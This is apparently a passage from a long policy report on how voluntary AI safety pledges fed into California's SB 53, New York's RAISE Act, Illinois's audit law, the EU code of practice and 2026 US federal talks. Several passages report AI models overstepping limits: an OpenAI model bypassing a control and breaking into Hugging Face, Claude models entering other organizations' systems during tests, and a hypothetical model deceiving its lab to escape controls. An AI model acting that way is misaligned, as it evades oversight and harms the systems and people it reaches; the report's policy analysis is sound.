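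Wiener's SB 53 adopted most of this but not the independent evaluation. An earlier version would have required audits starting in 2030. The committee analysis lists that requirement among the provisions that legislators removed or weakened "to address opposition concerns". They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside auditors and testers.

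Anthropic was the only frontier lab among SB 53's registered supporters. It wrote to the committee that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and contrasted them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Several trade associations opposed SB 53 or asked for amendments. One was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. The associations objected that small companies can also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese lab DeepSeek as an example. The expert report had raised the same concern.

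Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for other states.

### How SB 53 enforces a company's own promises

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists ten topics that a company's framework must cover. They include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, whether it uses outside testers, how it protects its model weights, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. Nobody has to approve the framework, but once the company publishes it, the law requires the company to comply with it.

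Suppose a lab promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, then releases a model without the test. Under SB 53, an employee who works on safety can report this to the attorney general, and the lab may not retaliate. The attorney general can then sue for up to $1 million because the lab broke its own framework. Before SB 53, the lab might not have broken any law, a gap that the expert report had pointed out. The state also doesn't have to show that customers cared about the promise, a requirement that can be an obstacle under deception law.

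If the framework had promised outside tests only "where appropriate", the attorney general would have almost nothing to enforce. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer, a lead writer of the expert report, and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain that the law lets the company choose its standards and methods. A company can also replace a strong promise with a weak one if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one.

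The law partly addresses this by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lab can't write a vague framework and then claim to take precautions it doesn't. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

The fine is also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the law treats as large, and 0.01% for a lab with revenue of $10 billion. However, each violation counts separately, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. The EU's maximum fine for the $10 billion lab would be about $300 million.

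Incident reporting is also narrow in scope. Under the law, the theft of a leading model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that earlier drafts set a lower threshold and that governments may now learn less about emerging dangers. Even without an injury, a lab must report a model that deceives it to escape the lab's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

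### Does the law reward vague promises?

Before SB 53, an ambitious promise brought a lab good publicity, and breaking it risked only embarrassment. Breaking one can now also lead to a lawsuit, so the law gives labs a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

Anthropic's behavior fits this worry at first glance. GovAI notes that the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, but still describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This arrangement could let a lab keep its more ambitious goals in a document that no attorney general can enforce. On February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause.

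Both have more innocent explanations. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, none of which version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy still covers, so Anthropic had to address them elsewhere, whatever it thought about lawsuits. As for the pause, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he started months before SB 53 passed.

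It is also unclear whether a second document would protect a lab. The law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a prosecutor could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition too. The ban on misleading statements applies to what a company says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Anthropic argued in its letter that the stronger incentive is the opposite one, because without a law labs might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. This seems right about disclosure, since a large lab can no longer save effort by publishing nothing. It is less convincing about safeguards, because a lab that weakens them can still comply with SB 53 if it discloses the change. As the legal deadlines approached, leading labs published fuller but still weak frameworks, which is consistent with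 both effects.

Labs do have an incentive to promise less, but Anthropic's separate framework is weak evidence that this incentive has changed anything yet. Comparing each lab's legal framework with its voluntary policy over several years would give better evidence. If labs steadily moved their firm promises from the legal framework to the voluntary policy, the law would be the most likely reason.

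### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. The original bill was stricter than SB 53. It prohibited large developers from releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

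Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on the condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 addressed this by aligning the law with SB 53. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no ban on unsafe releases, and the maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) adds that an outside audit requirement in earlier drafts was also dropped.

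New York kept a few provisions that California lacks. A framework must describe the company's methods "in detail", companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office can consider adding further reporting rules. Large developers must also register before they develop or release a frontier model in the state. The registration form covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not safety. A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

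Illinois followed the same model in July 2026. Its law is the third built on what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template, and parts of the text match California's word for word. The major addition is a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

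The law requires companies to register starting in January 2027, and to publish a framework and hire an auditor starting in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires a comparable audit.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it. TechNet, a trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

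Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, raised a different problem. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework, but the model may still be dangerous if the framework is inadequate. He would like outside evaluators to judge the risks of the model itself. TechNet's objection would apply even more strongly to such evaluations, since it is usually harder to judge whether a model is safe than whether a company kept its promises.

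### What the European Union added

The EU's AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, says they apply to only a small number of companies.

The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) draws heavily on the kind of framework that labs had already written. A company that signs must decide in advance which risks it considers acceptable, then go ahead with a model only if the risks meet that standard. It must also maintain security that can withstand attacks by insiders and by hackers without government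 backing, and report any theft of model weights within five days, even if no one was hurt.

Of the four instruments' provisions, this one comes closest to codifying the promise to stop. Anthropic signed the code, so when it removed the pause from its own policy, it was still bound by a similar commitment in Europe. But each signatory defines acceptable risk for itself, and a company eager to release a model could choose a lenient definition. Unlike under SB 53, a regulator can challenge that definition.

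The code also provides for independent evaluators to test the model, which is closer to what Wisor wanted than the Illinois audit is. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company can skip the outside tests if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. In a field with few evaluators, a company could use the second exemption fairly often.

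Signing the code is optional. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the code a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations of AI developers elsewhere. For example, under an Illinois bill separate from SB 315, a developer would count as having met certain safety duties if it agreed to be bound by the EU's requirements.

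The Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. On paper, these powers are much stronger than those of any American state, but they are still new.

### Did the pledges lead to the laws?

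The state laws clearly copy content from earlier voluntary commitments. They require the same kind of document that Anthropic first published in 2023, with capability thresholds, matching safeguards and a process for revising it. They also mention "multiple-tiered thresholds", which resemble Anthropic's levels. A company can meet the duty to report on a new model by publishing a system card or model card, as the labs already did. The laws' security provisions use the phrase "unreleased model weights", which also appears in the White House commitments of July 2023 and is unusual enough that legislators are unlikely to have come up with it by themselves.

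The laws also include provisions on reporting incidents to a government by a deadline and protecting whistleblowers, neither of which the companies had promised to do. In California, those provisions draw more on SB 1047 and the expert report.

Legislators also cited the pledges. A finding in SB 53 states that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient reports, so reporting has to be mandatory. The companies' behavior supported the case for a mandate by showing both that frameworks were practical and that voluntary ones were not enough. New York's law contains almost the same sentence, which is good evidence that New York copied California but adds little to the evidence that pledges influence lawmakers. As evidence of that influence, the three state laws are closer to one success than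 to three.

The companies' positions changed from bill to bill:

| Bill | Ban on unsafe releases? | Labs in favor | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yes | xAI's Musk; Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | No | Anthropic | Trade associations |
| RAISE Act, after Hochul's changes | No | OpenAI, Anthropic | Parts of the industry had fought the original |
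| SB 315, signed in 2026 | No | OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet, over the audit |

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later supported SB 315. The bills had moved much closer to what it already did, so its support doesn't show that it had become more willing to accept new restrictions. As with the ban on plastic microbeads, large companies that already complied also had more to fear from a patchwork of rules than from a single mild one. An OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that the company preferred federal rules but thought that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could help set a national direction.

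Pledges influenced the European rules later in the process. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators settled the duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, when hardly any lab had published a framework, so the labs' frameworks can't have been the main reason for those duties. They had much more influence on the code of practice, which experts drafted after the Seoul commitments.

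Pledges clearly shaped what these laws contain, but it is much less clear that they caused any of the laws to pass. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and California's legislature had already passed SB 1047 over the objections of several signatories. Without the labs' frameworks, California might have passed nothing, or tried again with a bill more like SB 1047. SB 53 succeeded partly because it required so little that was new from the largest companies.

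This also limits how much the laws add. In most of the older cases, a law's main benefit was to bind the companies that had promised nothing. The state AI laws mostly bind labs that were already publishing frameworks. Most of the Seoul signatories that never published one are fairly small, and some of them probably fall below the revenue or computing thresholds.

### Do laws only follow what companies already do?

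When Karnofsky helped develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, one of his goals was to test practices that could later become rules. In his 2026 account, he wrote that a safeguard can influence policy if companies already use it widely or support it in public. He hoped the voluntary practices would be a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and thought they "might be the best we could get" if it was weak.

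This implies that laws will mostly adopt what companies already do and leave out ambitious safeguards, at least for now. The state laws are largely consistent with this. No state requires protection against government-backed hackers, which Anthropic stopped promising to achieve alone, or a halt to development when safeguards are not ready. Each time a governor or legislature had to choose between a stricter version and one closer to current practice, the one closer to current practice became law, in New York even after the stricter version had already passed.

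The Illinois audit requirement fits Karnofsky's condition better than it first appears to, because it extended one lab's practice to its competitors with the support of two leading labs. GovAI notes that a third party reviews each year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. The Illinois law is broader, because the auditor checks compliance with the state's framework and disclosure rules and the public can see a version of the report. Most labs were not paying outsiders for annual compliance checks, and California and New York had both dropped their audit requirements.

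It also suggests that a practice doesn't have to be common to become law. One prominent lab had adopted outside reviews, and within a few years a state required a stronger version from every lab of similar size. This might give advocates some encouragement, although an audit costs a lab far less than a delayed release would.

The EU is a better counterexample. Its regulator can recall a model, a power no company had volunteered to accept. Legislators created that power in a general law on AI without needing a pledge to copy. If this is typical, pledges are useful for writing the details of a safety process, but the power to overrule a company has to come from another source.

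### Britain's promise to codify

Britain had the most explicit plan to turn AI pledges into law. It hosted the Bletchley summit, co-hosted the one in Seoul, and had an institute ready to test models. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After winning the July 2024 election, it repeated the plan in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's program for Parliament. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the voluntary agreements on testing were working and that he intended to make them legally binding within the next year.

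In 2025 the Guardian reported that UK ministers had delayed their AI bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration, then delayed it again in favor of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. At the end of 2025 the government had still not introduced a bill, and labs could still decide whether to let its AI Security Institute test their models.

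## Have voluntary agreements brought a US federal AI law closer?

Like Britain, the United States had no national law on the safety of frontier AI models in early December 2026. Leading labs had twice made safety promises at the White House, in 2023 and 2026. A binding executive order followed the first promises within about three months. The labs made the second promises on the same day the president promised not to limit AI development. A pledge's effect seems to depend heavily on what the government already wants to do.

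### The order that followed the first pledges

President Biden signed the executive order on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defense. Companies that were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their red-team tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

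The order overlapped a lot with the companies' earlier pledges to test their models, protect the weights and share information about risks, but it made only the reporting compulsory. A lab with poor tests or weak security could comply by describing them honestly, and the Commerce Department could not stop it from releasing the model.

Even these duties lasted less than 15 months. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. He did not need a vote in Congress because Biden had imposed the duties by executive order.

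The pledges formally stayed in place, because they were separate from the order and the companies had promised to keep them until binding rules covered the same issues. The order's most durable contribution to law was probably its threshold of 10^26 operations, which California, New York and Illinois all use to decide which models their laws cover. That threshold did not come from the pledges, which defined their scope by comparison with existing models.

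In 2025 Congress argued more about state AI laws than about federal safety rules. In May the House voted to stop states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither the ban nor the order would have created a federal safety standard for frontier models.

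### The summer of 2026

Pressure for a federal law grew in 2026 after several labs' models got into systems they were not supposed to reach. One of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. In August OpenAI disclosed that the model had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web, according to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026). Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission during tests. Meta also disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

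Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, describes growing alarm about AI while senators were negotiating a bill. In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, partly because he thought the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone within the decade. The following Monday, AI-related stocks fell around the world after the leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development.

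OpenAI had asked for a law on September 9. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the main requests:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment;
- stronger cybersecurity requirements;
- clear rules for reporting incidents;
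- monitoring for misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend;
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls;
- an alignment evaluation that a model must go through before release.

This went well beyond the reporting duties in Biden's order. OpenAI also backed four California bills, on subjects such as independent evaluation and standards for auditors, and Governor Newsom had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states build what amounts to a national baseline and Congress later codifies it.

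Stanciuc warns that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind. Large labs already have the staff for testing and reporting, so these rules would burden smaller competitors more. But the rules OpenAI asked for could also delay its own releases, and it had opposed a California bill with much the same aim two years earlier.

### The Senate talks

A federal law looked possible for a few days. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The main negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

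They had not published a text, but people close to the talks described the draft to Reuters, whose reporting Stan (2026) summarizes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also preempt state AI laws. Another proposal under discussion would let the commerce secretary ask a company for proof that it was taking reasonable precautions.

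The summer's incidents had probably made senators willing to consider the power to block a release. That power did not come from any company's pledge or state law.

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any deal to make developers work with government experts, while Cruz preferred a role for "independent judges". Federal preemption was another obstacle, because some supporters of strict rules did not want to lose existing state laws.

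Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate on September 16, signed by twenty organizations including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. The groups accepted that the labs had made progress on voluntary transparency but objected that it reached "only as far as tech companies will allow". They said outsiders could not tell whether companies were following best practices or even keeping their own commitments. They asked for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would let states go further.

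The incidents only partly support the letter's point about transparency. The public learned of most of them because the labs disclosed them, so voluntary disclosure clearly had some effect. But disclosing a break-in does not prevent the next one, and the labs could decide how much to reveal.

The talks soon lost momentum. On September 15, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. Meanwhile, two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). By September 16, there was almost no chance of a law before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). Early on September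 29, their *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections.

### What the accord requires

Trump and the company leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities later that day. Trump also called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes AI chips.

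The text fits on one page and describes "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
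2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The promise about hacking is a direct response to the summer's incidents, and the board committee goes beyond the White House commitments of 2023. Otherwise the accord is less specific than what most of the same labs had already signed at Seoul. It has no deadlines, no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and no promise to hold back a model that crosses one. The companies also did not promise to publish the auditors' findings.

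The accord has the same weakness that Wisor saw in the Illinois audit. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the companies decide what counts as good enough, at least until they agree on common standards.

Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would watch over the industry. He said he would also name someone to oversee the agreement. He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat a company's broken promise as deception.

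Some attendees described the accord very differently. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The accord is compatible with either view, since it says only that codifying it in law "may make sense" over time.

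### Did the accord block Warner's bill?

Earlier the same day, Democratic Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which needs no vote but lets any senator block the bill by objecting. Cruz objected. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.

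| | OpenAI's request, September 9 | Warner's bill | The accord, September 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Common protocols for testing and assessment | Government access 45 days before release | An auditor or evaluator who works with the company |
| Condition for release | Alignment evaluation | Access for the board beforehand | None |
| Incident reports | Clear rules, with prompt notice if a model gets around security | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security | None to the government |
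| Standards | National law | Government board | The companies, through regular meetings |

Cruz gave several reasons, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He also said that Congress should not legislate hastily or in a closed manner, and that he was still working on a bill with Thune and Klobuchar.

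His reported reasons did not include the accord, which the White House released later that day, and his wish for federal preemption and concern about China were much older. It would therefore be wrong to treat the blocked bill as a case of a pledge stopping a law, even though both happened on the same day. The bill's failure is also a weak sign of the Senate's views, since one senator could have blocked it even if the other 99 had supported it.

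House Speaker Mike Johnson is a better example. After the White House meeting, he promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation. On safety, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. A legislator would talk this way if a pledge had given him a reason to wait. But Johnson had not been about to pass a law, so the accord may only have given him a better answer to reporters.

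Other senators drew different conclusions from voluntary action. Thom Tillis, a Republican, hoped the industry could work out which "self-imposed regs" it could accept, perhaps with some kind of certification. Andy Kim, a Democrat, argued for Warner's bill and mentioned the steps some companies had taken to reduce risks. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, doubted that companies heading for the largest stock offerings in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

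Schatz had a point about the sums of money involved. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But competition for investors had not removed all restraint. OpenAI said that day that it would delay its own stock offering until it could make confident decisions about safety, and the Associated Press reported in its story on the accord that the company had stopped the rollout of a new model the day before. However, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the Hugging Face incident.

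### The case for leaving it to the companies

Trump mainly argued that rules would slow the United States down in a race with China that has no second place. He also said that AI models were too complex for outsiders to examine, and that the companies understood they had to police themselves. Asked why the public should trust them, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

The complexity argument seems inconsistent with the accord itself, which relies on outside auditors. If an auditor can examine a lab's controls for the lab's board, a qualified evaluator could do so for a government agency. Complexity is a better argument against having legislators write detailed technical rules, which they may well get wrong.

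Johnson made a related argument that deserves more weight. A House task force had earlier proposed principles and legislation for AI, and he said technical progress had made them obsolete. A statute that named particular tests in 2024 might have been out of date by 2026. Warner's bill tried to solve this by letting a board set and change the standards, though Cruz disliked how much power this would give the board.

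Some outsiders saw value in the voluntary approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step toward an industry standard but said it left important questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia was more skeptical, arguing that incidents like the summer's would do more damage as models improved.

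The China argument applies more to some rules than others. A ban on training large models could make American labs lose their lead, whereas a duty to report break-ins within 72 hours would burden them very little. Trump did not distinguish between the two, and neither did most people in the public debate.

### What the companies paid for

Companies can ask for a law in public and work against it elsewhere, so their spending is worth comparing with their statements. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on. Lobbying reports list bills but not the company's position on them, so readers can't tell from the reports whether OpenAI was supporting a strict bill or trying to weaken it.

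Election spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports one national framework instead of separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and later signed the September coalition letter. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

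Meta set up its own groups and by early 2026 planned to spend about $65 million, mostly on state elections. Anthropic instead gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped found that group, also led ARI, so the publisher of the coalition letter had some connection to the industry's money. The demands in the letter still went well beyond what Anthropic and the others agreed to two weeks later.

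Anthropic's donation is consistent with its public position. OpenAI is harder to judge. Brockman's donations were his own, not the company's, and a person can oppose state laws and still want a strong federal one. But a campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor discourages other legislators from writing any safety bills, including federal ones. Brockman's choice of cause also looks odd because OpenAI, where he is president, supported the final version of the act.

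All of these donations came before the summer's incidents, so they don't prove that OpenAI's request in September was insincere. Its conduct on a specific bill would be better evidence. A lab that wants binding rules could endorse a bill that lets the government block a release, and keep supporting it if negotiators drop the override of state laws. If it supports only bills with the override, it probably values the override most.

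### After the accord

The accord did not end the demand for a law among legislators who already wanted one. On one day in October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, presented a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats were still pursuing the subject on December 4, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

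The accord's effect on Republicans matters more, because they controlled both chambers and the White House in the fall of 2026. In mid-September, Thune and Cruz had been discussing a power to block releases, over the president's opposition. The accord gave Trump something to show a worried public, which may have made it easier for him to keep opposing a bill. Without it, another month of bad news might have pushed him toward one. This is the most plausible way the accord could have delayed a law, but nobody has direct evidence that it did, and the talks had stalled before he signed.

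There is also little evidence that the accord has prepared the way for a law. The main September proposals predate it and drew on other ideas, such as the duty of care and government testing. A later bill that required all four layers, or even just the board committee, would suggest that the accord had supplied some of the content. No such bill had appeared by early December, but that is weak evidence against the accord's influence, because less than ten weeks had passed since the signing and an election took up much of that time.

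So far, the accord has probably had almost no effect on legislation, though it is more likely to have slightly delayed a law than to have brought one slightly closer. A joint pledge by all the leading labs is the kind most likely to hold back a law, but by September 29 a law was already unlikely to pass before the election.

Earlier voluntary commitments may have done more to advance a federal law indirectly, through the states that wrote parts of them into law, than directly. Companies that now face several state laws have a stronger reason to want a national one, and OpenAI is openly seeking one through "reverse federalism." Cruz also treats the state laws as a problem that Congress has to solve. OpenAI and Cruz both want a single federal standard to some extent, and that puts the subject on the agenda, which the voluntary frameworks alone never did.

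A federal law that copied the accord and overrode state laws would make four promises legally binding, but it could also remove the incident reports that California already requires and the public audit summaries that Illinois will require from 2028. The September draft offered more in return because it included a power to block unsafe models. Whether a federal law would protect the public better than the state laws do depends mostly on whether negotiators keep that power.

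## Should AI safety advocates start with the companies or with governments?

Advocates can press labs to adopt a safeguard or legislators to require one. By early December 2026, neither approach had produced a US law that could stop the release of a dangerous model. The case for starting with the labs is fairly strong for safeguards that take money but little time, such as audits and published test results. It is much weaker for anything that would put a lab behind its competitors, including the halt to dangerous development that many advocates want most.

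### The labs-first case

Karnofsky described his plan in 2023, when he was looking for people to write case studies of safety standards. A government agency, nonprofit or industry group would publish a standard under which companies would test their models for dangerous abilities and hold a model back until certain protections were ready. Companies might adopt the standard because they agreed with it, because their employees or investors wanted them to, or because they expected regulation and hoped it would be based on something practical. Backing out would then be embarrassing. Over time the standard could become stricter and prepare the way for national and even international rules.

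He did not assume that voluntary standards often influence later law, and this was one of the questions he wanted the case studies to answer. An animal welfare expert had told him that the first version of a standard can matter a lot, because the people who revise it usually want to keep about the same number of companies participating. If AI standards work the same way, a weak first pledge will be hard to strengthen.

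In his 2026 account, Karnofsky listed three goals for the safety frameworks he had helped METR develop:

1. Give companies a reason to build safeguards urgently, because missing a public target would be embarrassing.
2. Try out practices that governments could later require.
3. Build agreement about the risks of AI and how to reduce them.

A voluntary pause was not a core goal. METR's proposal let a company continue in some circumstances if its competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to admit to its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

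Christiano expected more from the frameworks themselves. He thought a very good one, well implemented, might cut the risk by a factor of ten. But he agreed with critics that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction could hardly be called responsible, and he wanted regulation too. He expected the frameworks to help bring it about by informing officials about existing practices and making serious precautions look legitimate. His support depends on that prediction, which could be wrong, since he wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought the frameworks would make regulation harder.

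Wildeford adds that it is hard to write good rules for a technology before anyone understands it. He points to the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law whose reviews sometimes take more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects that environmentalists want. If companies try a practice first, legislators can see whether it works. Existing law covers some harms in the meantime. After a political consultant used a fake recording of President Biden's voice in robocalls, the government fined him $6 million under a 1991 law.

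Harris wants advocates to put more pressure on the companies. When Harris wrote, AI safety already had a few protest groups that demanded a pause and research groups that advised companies. It lacked organizations with permanent staff that would press a particular company for a specific change, first in friendly meetings and then, if it refused, through bad publicity. Harris suggested that AI safety donors pay experienced animal welfare campaigners to help, since AI safety had more money than campaigning skill and animal advocacy had the opposite problem.

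These arguments rest on five premises:

- Only a few labs develop the most capable models, so advocates have few companies to persuade.
- A company can adopt a safeguard faster than a legislature can pass a law.
- The labs know more about their models than governments do.
- A safeguard that is already in use shows legislators that it is feasible.
- If no law passes, the public still has the companies' safeguards.

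All five are at least partly true. Most of the disagreement is about how much they help.

### Few companies, expensive demands

A former campaigner at The Humane League raised the main objection to Harris's proposal. In his experience, food companies gave in when fighting a campaign would cost them more than meeting its demand. Cage-free eggs cost somewhat more than ordinary ones, but a company could calculate the difference. An AI lab that fell slightly behind might lose an enormous market, so the cost of giving in might have no clear limit. He gave the example of Google, which had more than 90% of the search market and still went into emergency mode when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing.

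He was much less sure a few weeks later, after Harris replied that if a small lead is worth that much, a campaign that endangers it is also a much bigger threat.

Suppose a week's lead is worth $100 million to a lab, and advocates want a safeguard that would delay its next model by four weeks, costing it $400 million. Suppose also that their campaign would make it harder to hire engineers, delaying the model by one week and costing the lab $100 million. The lab would refuse the safeguard. If a week's lead were worth $1 billion, both costs would be ten times as high and the lab would still refuse. In this example, the lab gives in only if the campaign would delay it more than the safeguard would, however much a week's lead is worth.

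An audit is different because it costs money but takes hardly any time. The same campaign easily wins a $5 million audit, and a more intense race makes winning even easier. But to win a one-year pause, campaigners would need to be able to set a lab back by about a year, and a campaign that only embarrasses the lab might not slow it at all.

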